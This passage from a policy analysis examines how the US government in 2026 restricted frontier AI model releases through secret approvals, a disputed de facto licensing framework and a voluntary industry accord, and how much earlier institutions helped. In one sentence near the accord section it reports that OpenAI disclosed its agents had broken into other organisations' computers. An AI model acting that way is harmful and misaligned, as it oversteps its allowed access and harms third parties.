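OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on the day of Lutnick's second letter it launched the model to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The law firm Steptoe reported that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". The government agreed to a broad release in July.

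Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, concluded that the voluntary scheme was really compulsory. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. Developers can plan for strict rules only if they know what the rules are. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argued that delay is especially expensive because a new model earns good profits for only a few months before competitors catch up. He also pointed out that companies build huge data centres expecting to sell to the whole world, and could not pay for them by serving a hundred approved customers.

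The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same charge from the other side of politics. It reports that officials finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the paper, fears that a president could use secret approvals to reward friends and punish critics. His worry is plausible, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February after a contract dispute, but it remains a suspicion about motive. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

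Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court for information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether companies that used it could share their models with allied governments. Britain's institute depends on such sharing.

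"Licensing" fairly describes June and early July 2026, when two leading developers needed the government's agreement to sell their best models widely. It is harder to say whether the word describes the system since August while the framework is secret. Kessler's testimony suggests that the threat of restrictions remains. When asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

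Adam Thierer warned in 2023 that Biden's voluntary guidance would become a "back-door regulatory regime". Something like that arrived, but under a president who had revoked Biden's order and through a law Biden had not used in this way. By late June, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, similarly called Biden's proposals "flawed and overly complex" but at least predictable.

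### Back to promises at the White House

On 29 September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' computers, Trump returned to the July 2023 method by signing a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a board committee read the results.

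The accord closely resembled what companies had promised Biden, though its outside audits went further. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to, and the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", much as Biden's officials had called the earlier commitments a first step.

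Trump went no further because, he said, America was ahead and he would "never stifle" a technology that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Vice-President Vance also preferred working with companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent break-ins.

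*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord. Six weeks later, the administration had still not said how it would check what the companies were doing. It acted faster on terminology, with an executive order issued the same day as the accord that required agencies to say "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to change its communications and computer systems to comply.

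### Whether the work of 2023 helped in 2026

Ben Buchanan said the Biden administration was building a foundation for its successors. The events of 2026 are the best available test of that claim, and they support part of it.

When Mythos appeared, the government already had agreements giving it access to frontier models and a team that knew how to test them. CAISI tested Anthropic's new filters before Fable returned, which gave officials some grounds for lifting the restriction after less than three weeks. Without such a team, they would have had to trust Anthropic's or Amazon's account, or build the expertise during the crisis. Kessler also credited CAISI with the assessment behind the original letter. That claim is harder to accept at face value because the government has not published the assessment and Kessler was defending a disputed decision.

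The institutions behind these policies were also weaker than they could have been. Kessler's bureau had $122 million a year for enforcement and was asking for $301 million, while the office responsible for telling it which models were dangerous had $10 million. The institute lost its director less than three weeks after Fable returned. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch but recalled the model within days. Testers could measure how hard the safeguards were to break, but nobody had decided the required level of difficulty.

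Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that a government without safety rules may have nothing to use except one-off private letters. Biden's order would not have filled that gap. It could require Anthropic to report its test results, but Anthropic was already sharing its models voluntarily, and Biden had claimed no power to stop a release. If Trump had kept the order, officials in June 2026 would probably have had more information but still no agreed standard for deciding whether Fable was safe enough.

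The repeal probably left Commerce staff with less practice. Under the rule the department proposed in 2024, they would have spent 2025 receiving quarterly notices, asking companies follow-up questions and learning which answers were worrying. They might also have published guidance telling other companies what to expect. Instead, the government began designing a process only after Mythos had frightened officials, and it used its strongest power before that process existed. Only Congress could have settled who may block a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, and it had not done so under either president.
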